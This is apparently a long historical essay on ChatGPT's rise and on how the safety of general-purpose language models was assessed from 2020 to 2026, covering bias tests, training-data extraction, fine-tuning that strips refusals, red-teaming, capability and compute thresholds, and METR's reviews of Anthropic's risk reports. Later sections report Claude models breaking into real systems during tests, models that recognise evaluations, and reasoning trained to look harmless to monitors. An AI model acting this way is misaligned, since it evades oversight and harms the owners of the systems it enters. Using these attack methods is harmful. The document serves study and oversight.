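OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026) and got there about seven months late. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the milestone on 31 July. By early November, an OpenAI product lead put the number at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, 2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* cites a December Bloomberg report that more than 100 million of the weekly users pay, which means more than nine in ten use ChatGPT for free.

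These are the company's own counts, and Orland's *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?* (2025) notes that they may include some people twice. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports a similar estimate from an outside research firm, Sensor Tower, which counted a billion monthly users of the app alone by June. The current figures, unlike those of early 2023, are probably not wrong by a factor of three.

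*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, provides the best evidence on what people do with ChatGPT. A program sorted 1.5 million conversations by topic without the researchers reading them. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent. Programming had a small share, but the study covered only ChatGPT's consumer plans and so missed most professional coding tools. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53 to more than 70 percent. By July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT. At the same ratio, 1.2 billion users would be about one adult in six.

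The early users were mostly men. TechSpot reported from the same study that 37 percent of users had typically feminine names in January 2024, and 52 percent did by July 2025. Almost half of users gave their age as 18 to 25. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, and that use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, where it started low. Six months after signing up, users sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start.

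Surveys of American workers found little growth, or a decline, in the use of generative AI at work. Marcus, in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, quotes one in which 12.1 percent of working-age adults used it at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6 percent a year later. In another, the share who used it at work at all fell from 46 percent in June 2025 to 37 percent in September. These results are compatible with the growth OpenAI reports, because most of that growth was outside work and much of it was outside the United States. The surveys were also taken before ChatGPT gained its latest 500 million weekly users. Still, they suggest that the number of users is a poor measure of how much work the technology does.

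People are also asking ChatGPT things they once typed into a search engine. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI said ChatGPT's search-like queries had reached a fifth of Google's volume. OpenAI did not explain how it compared the two.

### Other chatbots before ChatGPT

People have variously attributed ChatGPT's success to architecture, scale, the API, instruction training, a free chat page and falling prices. Nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects, but several earlier systems had some but not all of these.

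| System | Parameters | Human demonstrations or ratings in training | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google, January 2020) | 2.6 billion | No | None |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, June 2020) | 175 billion | No | API |
| LaMDA (Google, May 2021) | 137 billion | Yes | Small test groups from 2022 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, January 2022) | Up to 175 billion | Yes | API |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta, August 2022) | 175 billion | Yes | Free page, United States only |
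| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | Not published | Yes | Free page, most countries |

OpenAI started charging for GPT-3 in October 2020, but over the next 25 months it attracted nothing like ChatGPT's following. GPT-3 had a waiting list for the first 13 of those months, so the year after November 2021 is a fairer comparison. New customers then got 18 dollars of free credit and could type into the Playground without writing code. From January 2022 they could use InstructGPT there. Members of the public could therefore have used something close to ChatGPT for free in the ten months before its release, but they would have had to find a page meant for developers.

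Google had strong dialogue models but did not release them to the general public. Meena was a transformer trained on conversations from social media. It scored 79 percent, compared with 86 for people and 56 for the best older chatbot, on a measure that averages how often replies make sense and how often they are specific to the conversation. Google did not offer a public demonstration, citing safety and bias. LaMDA was about 50 times larger than Meena, and Google fine-tuned it on human ratings of how sensible, interesting and safe its replies were. When ChatGPT appeared, LaMDA was still in a limited test, and DeepMind had decided not to release its own chatbot, Sparrow, for safety reasons, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

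Google had the architecture, the scale and the training, but it had no public users because it did not open LaMDA to the public. Even a public release might not have made LaMDA a success. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a free web page, and it drew some mocking headlines and no lasting audience. Meta had built it mainly for small talk, while ChatGPT could also write an essay or a computer program on request.

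### Weighing the explanations

No one at the time built an equally good chatbot without a transformer, which supports the case for the architecture. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an LSTM would have needed many times the compute, so the transformer probably made such a model affordable. But the transformer was already five years old in 2022, so it doesn't explain well why the chatbot appeared that year.

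Measuring the effect of scale would require giving models of different sizes the same instruction training and the same free web page. InstructGPT tested only the training. Contractors preferred its smallest version to the much larger GPT-3, which suggests that size mattered less than many people had assumed. Patel, in *John Schulman*, quotes Schulman as saying in hindsight that a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level "back in 2018 or 2019", but this is a guess, since nobody tried. Larger models do have a clear advantage in providing facts and advice, which people ask ChatGPT for. GPT-3 answered several times as many factual questions as GPT-2, and instruction training did not make the smallest InstructGPT model more truthful. A chatbot with 1.3 billion parameters might therefore have entertained people at first but not kept them using it.

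The great majority of people came to language models through OpenAI's own page, though some met them in other companies' products built on the API, such as AI Dungeon. The API indirectly helped language models reach the public, because its customers supplied the prompts that made InstructGPT better than models trained on academic tests. OpenAI could hardly have got these prompts from a model it had not released.

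Comparing the same model with and without instruction training, under the same conditions of access, would help show how much the training contributed to mass use. OpenAI came close to this comparison when it brought InstructGPT to the API. Raters strongly preferred the new models, but the general public did not start using them, so instruction training was not enough by itself. It may still have been necessary, since someone who asks a chatbot for a story and gets three story assignments back has little reason to return.

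The free chat page has the most direct evidence. In the same week as ChatGPT, OpenAI released davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback, for API customers (VentureBeat). The two models had similar abilities, but only ChatGPT, which had the free page, became a household name. The comparison is imperfect because only ChatGPT had the conversational training that Fedus thought so helpful. BlenderBot 3 is a counterexample to the idea that a free page was enough by itself. The page seems to have been the last thing needed, and to have worked because the model behind it was good enough.

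Falling prices are not a good explanation for the growth in use, because use did not jump after each cut. OpenAI charged 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for the full GPT-3 until September 2022, when it lowered the price to 2 cents. That was three months before ChatGPT, and the cut by itself did not bring a surge in use. Prices fell more steeply after ChatGPT's release. In March 2023 developers could use ChatGPT's model for 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance on MMLU fell from 20 dollars per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a factor of about 280.

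The public paid nothing, so prices mattered because they affected how much OpenAI could afford to give away. Sam Altman estimated in December 2022 that a chat cost the company a few cents. At 3 cents each, 5 million visits a day would have cost 150,000 dollars a day, which a company with Microsoft's backing could afford for a while. If each of today's 1.1 billion non-paying users had one chat a day at that rate, the cost would be 33 million dollars a day, or 12 billion a year. Cheaper computation therefore explains a good deal about how a free service could grow to its present size, though little about the launch.

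Each of these comparisons rests on one or two cases, so my reading of them is tentative. They fit best with the view that mass use required each of three steps: the transformer and scale made a capable model possible, human feedback made it usable by people who had never heard of prompts, and the free page let them try it.

### 2020 or 2022

The case for 2020 as the turning point is that developers could then build a product from a written prompt instead of labelled examples. On this view, ChatGPT repackaged existing technology. Heaven described it as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. GitHub Copilot and hundreds of other products were running on GPT-3 or its descendants before most people had heard of OpenAI.

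Those who prefer 2022 can point out that almost nobody outside the industry behaved differently because of GPT-3. A model that needs a carefully worded prompt is not much of a general-purpose tool for someone who doesn't know how to write one. With ChatGPT, ordinary people chose the tasks themselves, including many that no developer would have built a product for. Within about three months of its launch, Microsoft had agreed to invest billions more in OpenAI and had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing.

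Without OpenAI, the world probably wouldn't have waited much longer for a model like GPT-3 or a chatbot like ChatGPT. DeepMind had finished training the 280-billion-parameter Gopher by the end of 2020, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs was selling access to a model slightly larger than GPT-3 by August 2021. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had left Google to co-found Character.AI, which opened its free chatbot site in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. According to the report that Willison quotes, OpenAI hurried partly because it feared another company would release a chatbot first.

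If mass use means use by the general public, it is better dated to 2022 than to 2020, when developers first got a general model to build on. The delay was partly a choice, because OpenAI and Google could both have opened a public chat page earlier.

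## Judging the safety of general-purpose models, 2020 to 2026

Google and DeepMind held back their chatbots partly because they doubted that the programs were safe. Safety is much easier to judge for a system with one job. When Google tested its translation network in 2016, it knew what people would use the network for, so raters could score a sample of translations and compare them with the old system's. GPT-3 had no fixed list of uses. A customer could ask it for a translation, a contract summary or a eulogy, and OpenAI could not test uses that nobody had thought of yet.

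In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities held a workshop on GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports one participant's view that nobody can anticipate everything the model might do, because it accepts any text as input. The known uses also differed enormously in risk. The same model could attempt to recognise patterns in text or to run a suicide hotline, and the first is far easier to make safe.

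### Bias and extremist text

OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 included a test for gender bias. For 388 occupations, the team gave the model a prompt such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words as the continuation. Male words were more likely for 83 percent of the occupations. The team also averaged the logarithm of the ratio over all the jobs:

$$\frac{1}{388}\sum_{\text{jobs}} \log \frac{P(\text{female} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{male} \mid \text{prompt})}$$

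The average log ratio of female to male words was −1.11 for the plain prompt, −2.14 for "The competent detective was a" and −1.15 when "incompetent" replaced "competent". If these are natural logarithms, male words were typically 3 times as likely as female ones after the plain prompt and 8.5 times as likely after the "competent" prompt.

These numbers do not measure how much harm GPT-3 would do, which depends on its use. The bias may never affect the output of a program that sorts customers' emails, but a program that drafts job references could repeat it thousands of times a day. Several people at the workshop said that, for the same reason, it is hard to remove bias from a general model's training data, because people can only judge bias in a particular use.

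The team's tests for race and religion were cruder. They had GPT-3 and smaller models write about people of different races, then scored the results using a dictionary of positive and negative words. Text about Black people had the lowest score in five of seven models. But a passage about slavery gets a low score whatever attitude it expresses, and the prompts had forced the models to write about race. In the religion test, "violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" were among the 40 words most strongly associated with Islam in GPT-3's output.

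In 2021 Abubakar Abid and colleagues reported that when GPT-3 continued the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, 66 of the continuations involved violence. With "Christians" instead of "Muslims", the share was about 20 percent. Putting a short positive sentence before the prompt, such as one calling Muslims hard-working, reduced the share for Muslims to about 20 percent with the most effective adjectives. Developers can easily add such a sentence, but they have no reason to look for a fix unless they already know about the problem.

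OpenAI also examined deliberate misuse. Its researchers monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and fraud, and found no successful use of language models since GPT-2. Professional threat analysts told them that state-backed groups had not visibly changed their methods either. One reason was that the models were unreliable. If a disinformation bot writes nonsense 1 percent of the time, somebody still has to read everything it writes.

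In 2020, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. The institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist texts in 2019, but GPT-3 needed no further training, only a few examples in the prompt. After a few questions and answers in the voice of a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory, it answered further questions in the same voice. It also continued a neo-Nazi forum thread after a few posts. Producing extremist text now took much less skill and preparation, though the study does not show that the text would have recruited anyone. McGuffie and Newhouse thought OpenAI's control over the API limited the danger for the time being, and they worried more about a copy without such controls.

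Developers now train models to refuse some requests, run separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and ban certain uses in their terms. The workshop had discussed most of these methods and considered none of them a complete solution. A filter that blocks a slur, for example, also blocks members of a minority who have reclaimed the word. The strictest safeguards today guard against dangers that GPT-3 was too weak to pose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had built very strong biological safeguards after worrying test results, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

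### Private text in the training data

A language model can also do harm by repeating text from its training data, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed for GPT-2 in December 2020. They generated 600,000 passages with the model and looked for ones that it rated as highly probable but that an ordinary file-compression program could not shrink much. The compression test helped filter out repetitive text, which is easy both to predict and to compress. A stranger's phone number should be hard to predict or compress, so if the model assigns it a high probability, the number was probably in the training data.

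The team picked 1,800 candidates from these passages and confirmed, with OpenAI's help, that 604 came word for word from the training data. Dozens contained people's names or contact details, and one included a person's name, address, email and phone number. Some of the memorised text appeared in only one training document. Larger models memorised more than smaller ones.

Instruction training hid memorised text without removing it. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and printed other text, some of it copied from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about 200 dollars in API fees. Blocking that prompt stops the attack but leaves the text in the parameters, so a different prompt may still extract it. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces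 memorisation itself, because models memorise repeated text most, but it can't stop a model from memorising a document that appears only once.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and the replies

In March 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the best-known criticism of large language models. They argued that models were growing too fast for anyone to document their training data, and that web text over-represented people whose views were already widely heard. For example, Reddit users had selected the pages in GPT-2's training data, and a survey found that two thirds of American Reddit users were men. They also argued that the energy used in training contributed to climate change, which harmed people who would benefit least from the models. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences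 of words by probability without reference to meaning. Because readers supply the meaning, they wrote, people trust fluent text more than they should.

Gebru had co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left the company after a dispute over the paper. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, objected that the paper ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased. He had a point about energy, since David Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated in 2021 that one widely quoted estimate, which the paper had used, was 88 times too high. The language researcher Yoav Goldberg objected that most of the paper's criticisms had little to do with model size, because a small model trained on undocumented web text has the same faults.

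The claim about meaning has held up less well than the rest. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without ever showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal vectors, and when they edited those vectors, its next moves changed to match the edited board. Learning to predict the next token had led the network to represent what the tokens referred to, at least in a simple board game. METR's June 2026 progress report describes AI agents that recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. It is hard to see how a model could do this by only repeating patterns in text.

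Whether models understand language may matter less for safety than it seems. At the 2020 workshop, someone mentioned a man who had won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French. Similarly, a model that can carry out a harmful task can do the same harm whether or not it understands the task. The demand for documentation applies in either case, and the European Union has now made parts of it law.

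### Why a test score is a lower bound

A test measures what a model does with one particular prompt, and someone else may find a better one. Researchers call the search for the best performance elicitation. If $s(m)$ is the score with method $m$, then

$$\max_{m \,\in\, \text{methods tried}} s(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \,\in\, \text{all methods}} s(m)$$

A tester knows only what a model does under the methods the tester has tried. This limit matters a great deal when millions of people can try methods of their own, and little for a translation service whose owner fixes the method.

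In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 on school arithmetic problems that take several steps, and it solved 17.7 percent. When they added the words "Let's think step by step" before the answer, it solved 78.7 percent. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. The exact words mattered, since adding "Don't think. Just feel." instead gave 18.8 percent. Anyone who had tested this model without the first phrase would have concluded that it could barely do such problems.

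Further training can raise a score just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its finished base model, DeepSeek-V3, by reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. A safety test of the base model would have measured a system quite different from the one DeepSeek could produce with some additional training.

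Testers therefore want an upper bound on what a model can do, but have had trouble finding one. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish a ceiling without harder tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the model's mistakes, such as a poor choice of what to measure in an open-ended research task, and on the fact that the model fit the trend of earlier models.

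A score can also be too high if the model saw the answers in training. OpenAI had to correct for this contamination in GPT-3's results, and it affects METR's tests too. About 34 percent of the tasks in HCAST, one of METR's task collections, have public solutions, according to *Against the METR graph*, from the news site Transformer. So a score is a lower bound on a model's ability only for tasks whose answers the model has not seen.

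Modern models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which GPT-3's testers had no reason to worry about. A model might then behave better than usual or hide an ability. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this awareness weakens the results of tests for misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend).

Evaluators now rely less on their own tests. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and its written reasoning for ten business days, but its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This evidence covers much more than METR could have tested in two weeks, though it makes the evaluation depend on the company under examination.

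### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Scaling laws let OpenAI predict GPT-3's loss before training it, but nobody could have predicted from the loss that the model would be able to add three-digit numbers. In a February 2022 paper, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that companies will keep building large models because predictable loss makes them a safe investment, even though the models' abilities are unpredictable and the companies therefore don't know what they are about to release. DeepMind's Gopher models showed the same pattern as GPT-3. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about 30 percent on the academic test MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent.

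As an example of a use no one had planned, the team also gave language models the records of criminal defendants and asked whether each would reoffend. The larger models predicted this more accurately than the small ones but showed a racial bias like that of COMPAS, a program some American courts use. A developer who had tested only writing and question answering would not have known that the model could do this.

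In June 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Their dozens of examples included WiC, the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed, perhaps because of the decoder's mask. But PaLM, a decoder-only model that Google trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, scored above chance, so the design did not make success impossible.

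Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that much of the apparent sudden improvement in larger models came from how researchers scored the tests. In GPT-3's arithmetic tests, for example, one wrong digit made the whole answer count as wrong. When the team gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large test collection, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. The team also produced apparent emergence in small image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

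This explains many of the jumps, but it is less reassuring than it first appears. For some dangers the all-or-nothing measure is the right one, since a ten-step computer attack doesn't get into the network if only nine steps work. A smooth measure also helps only if somebody thought to measure that skill in small models beforehand. Schaeffer's team found the smooth curve for arithmetic after large models were already known to be able to add. Other researchers have since found tasks on which performance stays near chance until the loss drops below a certain level, even with smoother scoring, so the choice of measure may not explain every case.

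Forecasts have improved since then. Before finishing GPT-4, OpenAI predicted its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which turns a product of many small chances into a sum. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley used elicitation to forecast abilities. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller model size. They measured how far different amounts of fine-tuning data shifted that size, and could then predict when models would manage the task without fine-tuning. Their method worked up to about four times the compute of the models they had tested, a smaller increase than that between many successive generations of models.

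METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, rather than its loss. In March 2025 it timed human experts on its software tasks and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour. The trend gives a useful general expectation of progress, and METR relied on such trends when it assessed Mythos 5. But the trend doesn't predict which particular task a new model will suddenly manage, and it becomes hard to extend once models finish the longest tasks on the list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) names the possibility of sudden change with scale as a limitation of the company's safety case.

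### Access after release, and before it

A developer that offers a model through an API can still act against misuse after release. Later experiments showed that training a downloadable model to refuse harmful requests does not replace this control. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot using one GPU and less than $200. A safety test of a downloadable model should therefore include the most harmful version somebody could make by modifying it.

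Customers can also undo a model's safety training through an API that offers fine-tuning. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can screen the examples customers upload and check the resulting models, and it could withdraw the feature.

Keeping a model closed also delays others for only a limited time. Participants in the 2020 workshop guessed that OpenAI had six to nine months before others reproduced its results. DeepMind did so in about seven months with Gopher, and AI21 did so in about 14 with a model that customers could use.

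By 2026 a model could do harm before its release as well as after. AI companies use their newest models to write software and run experiments, often months before customers see them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it a real connection. A first search of about 141,000 records found three of the cases. Anthropic came across the records containing the fourth while gathering material for METR, then searched 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

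Partly for this reason, METR now favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over testing each model just before release. In a trial in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the trial, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act outside their developers' control.

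### From model cards to capability thresholds

In 2018 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed that every model come with a model card, one or two pages stating what it is for, how well it works for different groups of people and where it should not be used. The format suits a face-recognition system better than a model that can continue any text. OpenAI published a short card for GPT-3, but its entry on intended uses could not be very informative.

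OpenAI published a system card of about 60 pages with GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card describes the whole product, including its filters and instruction training, and reports what testers found before and after the developer added them. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make GPT-4 do harmful things, a practice known as red-teaming. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. It found the model ineffective at this, but it had tested an early version without fine-tuning it for the task, so the result was another lower bound on what the model could do.

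Red-teaming finds problems that no benchmark contains, because the testers react to the model. In 2022 Ganguli's team at Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attacks by 324 paid workers on models of several sizes. Models trained on human ratings became harder to attack as they grew, while plain language models did not. Red-teaming can't show that no problems remain, because a few hundred people working for some weeks will try fewer prompts than the public does on the first day of release.

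From 2023 the leading companies also specified in advance which model capabilities would concern them. Anthropic published such a policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The policies set capability thresholds, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, and link them to safeguards. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had built GPT-2 before working out what risks it posed.

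In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some development of its Astra model after internal tests showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI paused the work after classing the model as "Critical", its highest threshold for cybersecurity. The commentator Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that a wide release was still on track.

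The companies write these policies themselves and can change them. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the third version of its policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show the risk was under control. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Anthropic's August 2026 report also updated two of the thresholds.

Thresholds are also hard to apply, and they aren't enough to decide what to do, because well-informed groups can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company would start to worry when progress had doubled from its earlier pace, and in August 2026 it believed this had not happened, though with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR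 examined the same question with extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers needed something easier to measure and chose training compute. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat training compute above $10^{23}$ FLOP, combined with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video, as a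 sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above $10^{23}$ | Above $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, largest version (2019) | 3.3 × 10²² | No | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
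| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

The figures for Chinchilla, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama were calculated as $6ND$, counting only active parameters for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3's training compute was three times the lower European threshold, so a company releasing it in Europe today would have to document it. The upper threshold is 32 times GPT-3's compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, more than 300 times GPT-3's total.

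Compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. A compute threshold also spares small companies, since a training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP costs millions of dollars. But compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than its abilities. DeepSeek-V3 is far more capable than GPT-3 yet falls below the $10^{25}$ threshold, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone first has to notice that the model warrants it.

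The rules for modified models have a similar gap. Under the guidelines, a company that changes someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2 percent, and raters saw a large difference. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide whom to examine, but it does little to predict what the examiner will find.

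### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic first published an overall argument about the danger from its own models in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk of a misaligned model contributing to a catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without redactions and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day. By August 2026 the report had grown to 186 pages, and Anthropic had raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing security incidents.

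Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It argues that if these claims are wrong, monitoring and other barriers should stop most of the damage. The evidence against hidden misalignment includes experience with earlier models and experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned ones. One section of the assessment contains Claude's own review of it.

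Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the July 2026 models was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

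These two judgements are consistent. Evaluators can show that a model can't do something by giving it hard tasks and watching it fail, although it might succeed with better elicitation. Showing that it would not do something harmful if it could means inferring its behaviour in situations they can't safely create, from tests it may recognise as tests. The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also weakens with each new model. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

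Monitoring has a related weakness. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, but a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists an incident from Anthropic's report in which training had exposed this reasoning to grading. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples of Anthropic's monitoring that the public version of the report leaves out, and these led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

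The review had limits. METR's team worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

An outside reader can still find errors this way. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of automating research. The claim rested partly on a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. The absence of such reports is reassuring only after a model has been in use for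 a while.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff members received company computers, desks and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company gave up any veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Outside readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing but otherwise have to trust METR.
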